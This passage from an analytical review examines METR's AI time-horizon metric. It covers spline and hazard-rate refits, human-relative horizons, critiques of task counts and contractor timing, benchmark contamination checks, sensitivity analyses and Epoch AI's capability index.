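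The confidence intervals are also a reason for caution. Nguyen and Fithian sensibly base them on the 79 task families rather than the thousands of runs, because similar tasks give similar results. For most individual AIs, the interval for the improvement includes zero. The evidence for the new models therefore comes from pooling all 26 AIs, and even there Nguyen and Fithian claim only that the point estimates favor the new models in every comparison. The intervals also compare each new model with the baseline, so they don't show whether Model 2's extra complexity makes it better than Model 1.

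The improvement is clearest for horizons at success rates above about 40%, which include the 50% and 80% horizons that METR reports. The baseline does worse almost throughout that range. The case for replacing the straight line is weaker at lower success rates.

### The plateau between two and 30 minutes

In both models, the fitted curve is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 0.2 for each doubling of human time between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 1 for each doubling elsewhere. A tenfold increase in time is about 3.3 doublings, so difficulty would rise by about 0.7 from 3 to 30 minutes and by about 3.3 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

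An AI with a 50% horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on 40% of 30-minute tasks, compared with 12% if difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes would take only a fifth of the improvement needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons on the plateau are also hard to measure precisely. An AI that succeeds on slightly more than half of the tasks throughout the plateau has a horizon near 30 minutes, but one that does almost as well, succeeding on slightly fewer than half, has a horizon near two minutes.

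The plateau is visible without a spline. Nguyen and Fithian grouped tasks of similar length and plotted the actual success rates of six AIs whose METR horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. The success rates level off over the same range of task lengths, and the baseline's curve doesn't follow them. However, all six AIs attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't six independent confirmations. Different tasks of 2 to 30 minutes might not produce a plateau.

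Nguyen and Fithian leave open why difficulty levels off. They note that where difficulty varies widely but doesn't rise with human time, it may be inherently hard to predict, or human time may be the wrong predictor. METR's own records suggest one reason human time could be a poor predictor. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 5-minute task with 25% overhead and a 15-minute task with 75% overhead both contain 3 minutes 45 seconds of actual work. An AI reads instructions almost instantly, so the two tasks might be equally hard for it.

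The overhead would have this effect only if it varied between tasks. If every task had the same three minutes of overhead, tasks with very different amounts of work would have similar human times, and difficulty would rise more steeply with human time. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. METR records its contractors' screens, so it could subtract the reading time from each attempt and check whether the plateau shrinks.

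A change in task type may also contribute. Most tasks shorter than a minute come from SWAA and need a single answer, while HCAST tasks require an AI to work through several steps on a computer. Even a two-minute HCAST task might have a minimum difficulty that has little to do with its length. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where the two sets meet, but there are few tasks near that length to show what happens there.

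Nguyen and Fithian can't test either explanation with their models, because they take METR's tasks and human times as given, although 29% of those times are experts' estimates.

### Which AIs' horizons change

Horizons change most for AIs that METR places between 2 and 15 minutes. Most of these AIs date from the GPT-4 era, including GPT-4o, which METR (2026) puts at 5 minutes in the January figures for TH1.1. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for this group fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, even though those intervals can be wide (1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4).

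For the strongest AIs, the baseline, Model 1 and Model 2 give almost the same success curves. These AIs solve most tasks on the plateau, and their 50% horizons lie well beyond it, where difficulty rises almost steadily again. The estimates quoted for current AIs therefore change little between the three models. For the weakest AIs, the curves differ mainly on longer tasks, which those AIs rarely solve.

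A trend line for 2023 onward starts with the GPT-4 versions, whose horizons are uncertain, but a rough calculation suggests that this uncertainty has only a modest effect on the doubling time. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in about 32 months, or one every five months. If GPT-4's true horizon was 7 minutes, the doubling time becomes 5.9 months, and if it was 1.75 minutes, 4.3 months. A twofold error in the starting horizon therefore changes the doubling time by less than a fifth, about as much as METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 did. The effect would be larger over a shorter period, which would contain fewer doublings.

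### Why the exponential trend survives

Nguyen and Fithian do not give a doubling time of their own. They say explicitly that they don't challenge the exponential growth, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Each statistical model uses only which AI attempted which task, how long the task takes people and whether the AI succeeded. The dates are used only afterwards, to plot the horizons. The fit therefore does not favour a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the pattern comes from the data.

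Moss fits the abilities and the trend together, so the trend can steady a noisy estimate for one AI, but the shape he chooses for the trend can also influence that estimate. Nguyen and Fithian's approach avoids this but doesn't quantify the uncertainty in the growth rate. It supports METR's claim of rapid growth without providing a second measurement of its speed.

### Does METR's chart show minutes or ability?

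Nguyen and Fithian also tried leaving minutes out of the chart. Each of their models estimates an ability, α, for every AI, which they call the Rasch ability after a standard exam model in which all questions share one slope. They took the abilities from Model 2, shifted and rescaled them to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and plotted them on METR's chart.

The two sets of points are almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's horizons are visibly closer to these rescaled abilities than to Model 2's own horizons. METR set out to measure how long a task AIs can complete, but it may have measured their general ability on the suite and expressed it in minutes.

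Two things help explain the match. First, the logarithm of an AI's horizon in the baseline is α/β. In Model 2, α/β is a difficulty level that the spline has to convert into a human time, and without that conversion it has the same form as the baseline's log horizon. Second, an AI's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and the plateau affects only part of the suite, so the straight line and the spline lead to nearly the same abilities. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this was not guaranteed and would have failed if the spline had been much further from straight.

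Both sets of estimates come from the same runs on the same tasks, so an R² this high doesn't independently confirm METR's numbers. With a shared slope and the same tasks for every AI, an AI's estimated ability depends mostly on how many tasks it solves, so the two methods were likely to rank the AIs in nearly the same order. The gaps between AIs also match, which is more informative.

If Nguyen and Fithian are right, a straight line on METR's chart is best read as a steady rise in ability. Under the shared-slope formula, each doubling of the horizon adds β to an AI's log-odds on every task, whatever its length. With β = 0.6, an AI that had a 50% chance of completing a task before the doubling has a 65% chance after it. A doubling time of 131 days would then mean that AIs improve by this much every 131 days, even if difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people.

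Labeling the estimates in minutes does require that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian argue that anyone who believes the relationship is curved should stop calling METR's estimates time horizons, though the estimates may still be valuable as measures of ability. Their conclusion seems fair for AIs on the plateau. It matters less for the strongest AIs, because the spline gives them nearly the same horizons in minutes as the straight line.

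### Equal multiples need not be equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian separate two questions. The first, which they call predictiveness, is whether human time predicts how hard a task is for AI. The second, comparability, is whether multiplying human time by a given factor raises that difficulty by the same amount at every task length. They say that comparability doesn't seem to have been discussed before.

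Human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, but only weakly between two and 30 minutes. As a result, the same multiple of time horizon doesn't reflect a comparable difference in performance across the scale. Nguyen and Fithian show this by plotting each AI's estimated chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together. An AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon also have fairly similar chances of success at every length, while similar multiples elsewhere on the scale correspond to much larger differences.

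This applies to horizons estimated with the spline and doesn't carry over directly to METR's published numbers. METR's horizons follow ability so closely that a tenfold rise anywhere on its chart corresponds to about the same gain in Rasch ability. The chart is therefore a reasonable record of progress in ability. But tasks that take people between 3 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI whose METR horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes, so the rise doesn't mean it has learned to do tasks ten times as long.

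Equal gains in ability needn't be equally useful either. METR warned in its January note that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. An AI with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex and take a person longer to fix.

### What happens beyond 30 hours?

The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, so the data don't show how difficulty changes beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect newly built, longer tasks to continue the nearly straight line. The curve could flatten again or become steeper, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that changes slope beyond one day.

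If difficulty levelled off between one day and one month, a small gain in ability would raise an AI's true horizon from one day to one month. If difficulty rose more steeply, the horizon would seem to stall even while ability grew as fast as before. Moss's forecast dates for a one-month horizon and a 125-year horizon assume that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time, so they could be wrong even if he picked the right trend for ability.

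A model that assumes a straight line can't reveal such a change. Nguyen and Fithian therefore recommend publishing the fitted curve of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks. METR's November 2026 update reportedly added tasks with far longer estimated human times, and fitting a spline to those results would be the first real test of whether the line stays straight. However, errors in the estimated human times for the longest tasks could create a false plateau or hide a real one.

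## How does success fall off as tasks get longer?

An AI's success rate falls with task length roughly as it would if the AI had the same chance of failing in every minute of the work. At least two other curves describe METR's results about as well. The curves give similar 50% horizons, but their 99% horizons can differ by a large factor.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed the constant chance of failure two months after METR published its first results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute for something that hasn't failed yet. If the hazard rate never changes, success falls exponentially:

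success rate = 0.5^(t / T50)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An AI with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole attempt. On this account, an AI with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If this is right, AIs are probably bad at recovering from their mistakes.

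Ord compared the model with METR's data by drawing exponential curves over METR's chart of success rates for six agents. The exponential curves fit better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others. He judged them about as good overall, even though they have one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He did not run a formal test and said that someone should.

The half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, also predicts the ratios between an AI's horizons. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model predicts a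 factor of only about three. The model therefore already seemed to slightly overestimate success on short tasks.

People didn't fit the model either. In METR's chart of human attempts, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he also pointed out that the chart mixes people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

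In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (June 2026), Holmes and Schmitt ran an independent test on different tasks, using 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve partly by programming. They took the five fastest human solvers' times as the human time, sorted the problems into six groups by length, and fitted an exponential curve to each AI's success rates. The median R² over 22 AI configurations was 0.92. For GPT-5.4, the exponential fit gave a half-life of 4.07 hours, and the usual logistic fit gave a horizon of 4.28 hours.

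This is decent support for the shape of the curve, though each fit has at most six points. Holmes and Schmitt also had to drop any group in which an AI solved nothing, which removes the cases where success fell fastest. The fit was poor for some AIs, with an R² of 0.47 for GPT-5.1. Holmes and Schmitt acknowledge that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one good idea, after which little work remains. An exponential curve can therefore fit well even where Ord's chain of steps doesn't naturally describe the work.

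### A failure rate that changes along the way

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to rise or fall during a task:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T50)^κ)

The shape parameter κ is unrelated to the κ in Moss's model. At κ = 1 the hazard rate is constant and the formula is Ord's. The hazard rises as the work goes on if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. When it falls, an attempt that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

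Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AIs and about 0.37 for people. Newer AIs had much lower hazard rates overall, but κ was not clearly related to capability. On 3 February he reran the analysis on METR's new data, which included Claude Opus 4.5, and the findings barely changed.

A day later, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. κ was significantly below 1 for every AI, which convinced him. A better fit alone wouldn't have, because the Weibull curve has an extra adjustable parameter. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A lower κ, closer to that of humans, would explain this, but Opus 4.5's κ was similar to that of other AIs.

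Here is what κ does to an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 34 seconds |
| Success rate on a 16-hour task | 6% | 16% |

At the same 50% horizon, an AI with κ = 0.7 does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than an AI with κ = 1. Its 80% horizon is shorter by a bit more than a third, and its 99% horizon falls to a sixth. People's κ of 0.37 would strengthen this effect, so a person with the same 50% horizon as the AI would do worse than it on short tasks and better on long ones.

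### Does the risk of failure really fall during a task?

Hamilton and Ord took a κ below 1 to mean that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had mentioned a simpler explanation in a 2025 footnote. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over easy and hard ones makes the hazard rate appear to fall even when it is constant within each task.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an AI has a half-life of one hour on the hard ones and eight hours on the easy ones. Its average success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate that gave 71% at one hour would give only 6% at eight. The overall curve flattens because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, not because the AI becomes more reliable as it works.

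Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects all such fits. Any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, or even rising ones. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a success curve uses only the average result at each length.

Repeated runs can help test whether a task's hazard rate is constant. If it is, the chance of succeeding on the task twice in a row equals the chance of succeeding once on a similar task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks if the mix is the same at every length. In the example above, the AI succeeds twice in a row on 55% of one-hour tasks and once on 55% of two-hour tasks. So if hazard rates are constant, the curve for two successes should be the ordinary success curve moved one doubling of task length toward shorter tasks. A falling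 hazard rate would move it by more than one doubling, and a rising one by less.

In METR's data, Zhao found no AI whose shift was clearly more than one doubling. For the strongest AIs, the median shift was 0.39 doublings on TH1 and 0.52 on TH1.1, which suggests a rising hazard rate. Runs launched together might agree because they share a technical fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In that comparison, the shift was clearly below one doubling for all five of the strongest AIs on TH1, and for three of the five that could be tested on TH1.1.

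This doesn't establish that AIs get worse as they work. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest AIs had a shift clearly below one doubling. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, but longer tasks may contain harder work, and METR never runs the same task at two lengths. Still, the test removes the main reason for believing that the hazard falls, and Ord's change of mind seems to have gone further than the evidence supports. The Weibull curve still describes average success rates reasonably well, but it can't show what happens within a task.

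### Comparing AIs with people who also fail

Since people also fail more often on longer tasks, a fixed 50% success rate may be an odd standard for judging whether AIs have caught up with them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a human-relative horizon instead, which is the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. Its author finds it by taking METR's logistic curves for the AI and for people and calculating where they cross:

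log₂(human-relative horizon) = (α for the AI − α for people) / (β for the AI − β for people)

As before, α sets a curve's position and β is its slope. METR's human curve has α = 2.55 and β = 0.39, and GPT-5's has α = 4.1 and β = 0.58. With unrounded values, the curves cross at 269 minutes, so GPT-5 is more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the contractors.

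This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, also fit its growth much better than an exponential curve did. The author warned that this result depended heavily on which AIs were included.

When METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5, the human-relative horizon jumped from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the human slope, which was only 0.02 (0.40 for Claude and 0.38 for humans), so the two curves were almost parallel and crossed very far out. A difference of 0.04 would have given a horizon of about 15 months. Both success rates are practically zero at such lengths.

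The main objection concerns the human curve. METR thinks its contractors had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and said in its January note on limitations that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The measured curve gives people a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If properly motivated people would manage 50%, Claude's human-relative horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 36. Hamilton's κ of 0.37 for people has the same weakness because it comes from the same attempts.

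A commenter raised a second problem, suspecting that Claude's extreme horizon came from surprisingly poor results on much shorter tasks. Failing easy tasks makes a logistic curve shallower and brings its slope closer to the human one, so an AI could gain a longer human-relative horizon by becoming less reliable on short tasks. The author acknowledged that Claude did somewhat worse than earlier AIs on the shorter tasks, but replied that it still beat the contractors on them. The commenter also doubted that AIs' slopes were steadily approaching the human one. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but conceded that across all companies it was significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was included.

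The author doesn't take the 444 billion figure literally, and concludes that METR needs better human data. More broadly, nobody should treat the date when AIs reach a 50% or 80% horizon of some months as the date when they match people. METR's human curve, extended to month-long tasks, predicts that people succeed only a few percent of the time. This is a fair criticism of how people use METR's trend, but the human-relative horizon is too fragile a measurement to replace that trend, and its 1.9-month doubling time shouldn't count as evidence that METR's doubling time is wrong.

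### What depends on the choice of curve

The available data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven AIs and METR's logistic curve fit better for seven others. A combined score slightly favoured the logistic. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR tested both curves on tasks left out of the fit and found that they predicted about equally well.

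The choice of curve hardly matters for the 50% horizon. METR tried Hamilton's Weibull curve among its alternatives, and working back from its published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 50% horizon of about 11.2 hours with the Weibull and 12.0 with the logistic. The 80% horizons were both close to 70 minutes. The dispute over 80% horizons in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is about how to average over tasks of different difficulty. The most extreme alternative curve lowered a recent AI's 50% horizon by 35%. Even if the same reduction applied to Claude Opus 4.5 but not GPT-4, the doubling time between them would increase from about five months to about five and a half.

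The doubling time should also be similar at other success rates. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the version of Ord's essay on the research organisation Forethought's website, adds that if the hazard rate falls by some factor throughout a task, the horizon at every success rate grows by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. METR's original estimates fit this pattern, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

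According to Ord, however, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls horizons at this level deeply uncertain. The factor of 20 also varies with the fitted curves. A logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the κ = 0.7 example has a 99% horizon of 67 seconds, only twice the Weibull's 34. A twentyfold gap requires the two curves to differ noticeably at 50% or 80% as well, and small differences there grow quickly towards 99%.

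METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, but TH1.1 has only 228 in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every AI's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Until such a suite exists, the answer depends largely on the assumed curve. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 20 corresponds to about a year and a half of progress, so two forecasters who agree on every 50% horizon METR has published could still disagree by that much about when an AI will complete hour-long tasks 99% of the time.

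## How much rests on a few long tasks and on the analyst's choices?

A leading AI's time horizon depends on surprisingly few tasks, and reasonable changes to the analysis can lower it by a third or more. The doubling time changes less because it is estimated from AIs released over several years. But most of the changes METR has tried lower the newest AIs' horizons more than the older ones', which makes recent growth look slower.

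### Fourteen tasks

In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), the LessWrong author shash42 points out that only 14 tasks in TH1 take people between one and four hours, the range in which METR was ranking that year's leading AIs. Only six of the 14 take more than two hours, and most of those are capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

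METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours. The model failed all six tasks between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

By a rough calculation, solving one more task raises an AI's time horizon by about 10%, and solving four more raises it by about half. The range from one to four hours spans two doublings, with about seven tasks per doubling. If tasks are about as common on either side of that range and the slope stays the same, the horizon doubles for every seven extra tasks solved. The real scores fit this quite well. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the suite and GPT-5 scored 70%, a gap of eight or nine tasks if all tasks count equally. METR gave Opus 4.5 about twice GPT-5's horizon.

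### Could a developer train for the chart?

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but it has published a short description of each HCAST task. A developer could therefore buy or generate similar problems and train on them. If practice on hacking contests helped an AI solve four more of METR's tasks, its time horizon might rise from two hours to three without any improvement at other work. This could easily happen by accident, because developers have other reasons to train AIs for cybersecurity and machine learning.

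That is a possibility, and shash42 says he isn't accusing developers of targeting METR's chart. He suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the longer contests because Anthropic was wary of training it to hack, but he offers no direct evidence for that either.

As a partial test, Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR recalculated every horizon without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time.

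Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve optimising a program, so Barry thinks its scores are probably genuine, but a handful of tasks accounted for nearly five hours of its time horizon. Barry's test can't detect training on similar problems, because that would improve an AI's results on the private tasks too.

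shash42 had a further suspicion, that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. He recovered the trend from each AI's overall accuracy alone, without knowing which tasks it had solved. In the comments, a METR employee swapped in a different curve and still got exponential growth. Another commenter had estimated success at each length from nearby tasks only, and found a similar trend with wider error bars. shash42 then accepted that the logistic curve probably didn't matter.

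The METR employee's explanation was that AIs' scores rise at a roughly steady rate on tasks whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a log scale. The times humans take on those tasks turn that steady rise into exponential growth, so errors in those times matter more than the choice of curve.

### Contractors paid by the hour

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), argues that the data on how long humans take to complete the tasks are too poor to support any conclusion about the speed of progress. METR did not comment before publication, but it addresses most of his points in its paper and notes.

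One objection is that METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and has only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. METR answers that random errors in the times mostly cancel out. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's time by a random factor, drawn from the real spread of people's times, and the trend barely changed. Barry later estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true time. By the same formula, 80% of three-person averages fall within a factor of about 1.8, which is a sizeable error for one task but much less than the "enormous" uncertainty Witkin expected. Neither calculation accounts for a bias that all the contractors share.

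Witkin also objects that METR rewarded people for working slowly by paying them $50 to $100 an hour. Only the fastest person on each task received a bonus for speed. METR doesn't seem to have answered this directly, but Kwa and colleagues describe an incentive in the other direction, because contractors could earn more by giving up early and moving to a task with a better chance of a bonus. Someone with another task waiting also has little reason to drag out the current one, since the next one pays the same hourly rate. So hourly pay may have inflated the times somewhat, but probably less than Witkin suggests.

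His strongest objection is that the contractors were unfamiliar with the work. METR largely agrees and warns on its tracker that the times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. That affects the doubling time only if experts' advantage varies with task length.

Witkin thinks experts would save proportionally more time on long tasks. If he is right, the effect on the doubling time could be large. METR's horizons doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If experts were twice as fast as METR's contractors on the short tasks and ten times as fast on the long ones, the doubling time would be about seven and a half months.

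METR replied to this kind of argument in its January note on limitations, saying that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length shouldn't change the doubling time much. This reply is more convincing for the whole period since 2019 than for recent years alone, when horizons have covered a much smaller range.

The little direct evidence doesn't favour Witkin's version. In METR's comparison on its own code repository, one issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, while a harder one took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes. Maintainers were about 16 times faster on the short issue and 6 times faster on the longer one. Using maintainers' times would increase the ratio between the two tasks' lengths, which would make growth look faster. But two issues are too few to establish a pattern, and the contractor's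 solution to the harder one still needed changes.

Witkin's remaining objections are that the tasks are unrealistically tidy and that up to two thirds of the HCAST tasks might have leaked into training data. METR accepts that AIs do worse on messier tasks but found similar growth on them, and Barry's test suggests that leaks explain little of the trend. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, which ran the article, Witkin says that nobody should change their view of the speed of AI progress because of METR's chart. This goes too far, because the errors he describes would have to vary a great deal with task length to hide the growth.

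### Changing the analysis

In the March note, Barry tested how much METR's own choices matter. The effects on recent AIs are below, with the shared-slope figures worked back from the percentages he gives for Opus 4.6.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the regularization mistake | down by up to 20% | generally up |
| Use one slope for all AIs | down about 30% (Opus 4.6) | up by more than a third (Opus 4.6) |
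| Use other curves, including a separate spline for each AI | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | down 10–15% | little change |
| Correct for errors in human times | down about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | up about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |
| Remove public tasks | mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | mostly down |
| Remove SWAA, or the weights for task families | changes of less than 10% | changes of less than 10% |

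METR has already made the first change. The others are alternatives. Barry found that the horizons generally stayed within METR's very wide confidence intervals under reasonable analysis choices.

Several of the analyst's choices matter because even a few failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This strictly improved the AI's results, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve without those failures was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Sharing one slope across all AIs reduces this problem, because one AI's odd failures can no longer reshape its curve.

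The correction for errors in human times addresses a different problem. Many of the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. An AI that solves those tasks is then given too long a horizon. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra errors to the human times and extrapolated back to zero error. When he added about as much error as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to a 150% increase, which is why the range around his 30% correction is so wide.

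Some of the reductions in the table overlap, so they can't be added together. With human times corrected, METR's usual method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and the shared slope gives 7 hours 51 minutes, so the correction and the shared slope remove much of the same distortion. Removing the public tasks as well as correcting the times lowers the usual method's estimate further, to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original 12 hours.

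### Level and doubling time

Some choices change only the level of the trend. Averaging human times with the ordinary mean, for example, would lengthen them by about 25%. If the increase were the same for short and long tasks, the growth rate would not change.

Most of Barry's changes, however, could lengthen the doubling time because they affect recent horizons more than earlier ones. The regularization fix and the 8-hour cap lower recent horizons more. The correction for human times made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, and using other curves generally affects older AIs less.

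Lowering the latest AI's horizon raises the estimated doubling time much more over one year than over three. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 4.6 months. Lowering only Opus 4.6's horizon by 30% makes that 4.9 months, and lowering it by 60% makes it 5.5. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is about 3.3 months, and the same two reductions raise it to 3.9 and 5.3. The 60% reduction would therefore erase most of the apparent speed-up. These figures use only the first and last AI in each period, and a line fitted to all of them would move less.

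At least one known bias may instead lead METR to underestimate the pace of progress. METR discards failed human attempts, and people often fail the longer tasks more than half the time, so Kwa and colleagues think the times for these tasks may be too short. Barry doesn't correct for this in the note.

### More long tasks, but fewer measured times

METR developed TH1.1 partly to address the shortage of long tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. METR reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one.

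Those narrower limits leave out errors in the human times, because METR's bootstrap treats those times as fixed. From TH1 to TH1.1, the number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number that people had completed under a clock fell from six (43%) to five (16%). Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has warned that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

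*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how one such estimate was made. The contributor says that nobody completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester whom the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor insists that they were honest but distrusts METR's estimates as a group, and also thinks that the measured times are slightly too short, especially for difficult tasks. If both suspicions are right, a few of the suite's long tasks have measured times that are too short, while many have estimated times that are too long.

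Even when every task longer than eight hours was counted as taking eight, some AIs still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated task times can't fully explain such long horizons. The cap doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task that METR has recorded as taking six.

More long tasks with measured human times would settle much of this. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, asks why METR hasn't just paid for them. It notes that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks under four minutes, so those tasks now provide almost no information about its horizon. A METR researcher agreed in the comments that the suite could no longer measure Opus 4.6 accurately, but said that money wasn't the only obstacle. Collecting human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years, and the set was still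 incomplete. METR had also built a set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, with Epoch AI, but AIs were already solving part of it before the work was finished.

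## Has growth sped up, and does Epoch AI's evidence confirm it?

AI progress probably sped up in 2024. Epoch AI finds a faster pace since then in METR's horizons, in its own index of general capability and in a set of mathematics tests. But the evidence is too imprecise to confirm a specific doubling time such as METR's 89 days, and a change in the tests may explain part of the speed-up.

Only the index and the mathematics tests are independent of METR, since Epoch AI takes the horizons from METR's published results.

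### One score from forty benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because weak AIs all score near zero on it and, a few years later, strong AIs all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same exam model as Moss but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The model estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and a capability for each AI. Two AIs tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other AIs were tested on both. Google DeepMind, which makes some of the AIs in the index, funded and took part in the work on the method.

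The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It assumes that equal point gains represent equal progress, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On that assumption, a steeper trend means faster progress. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

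### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of growth changed in the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared one straight line with two lines joined at a bend, and the best-fitting bend fell on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an acceleration of 85% that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

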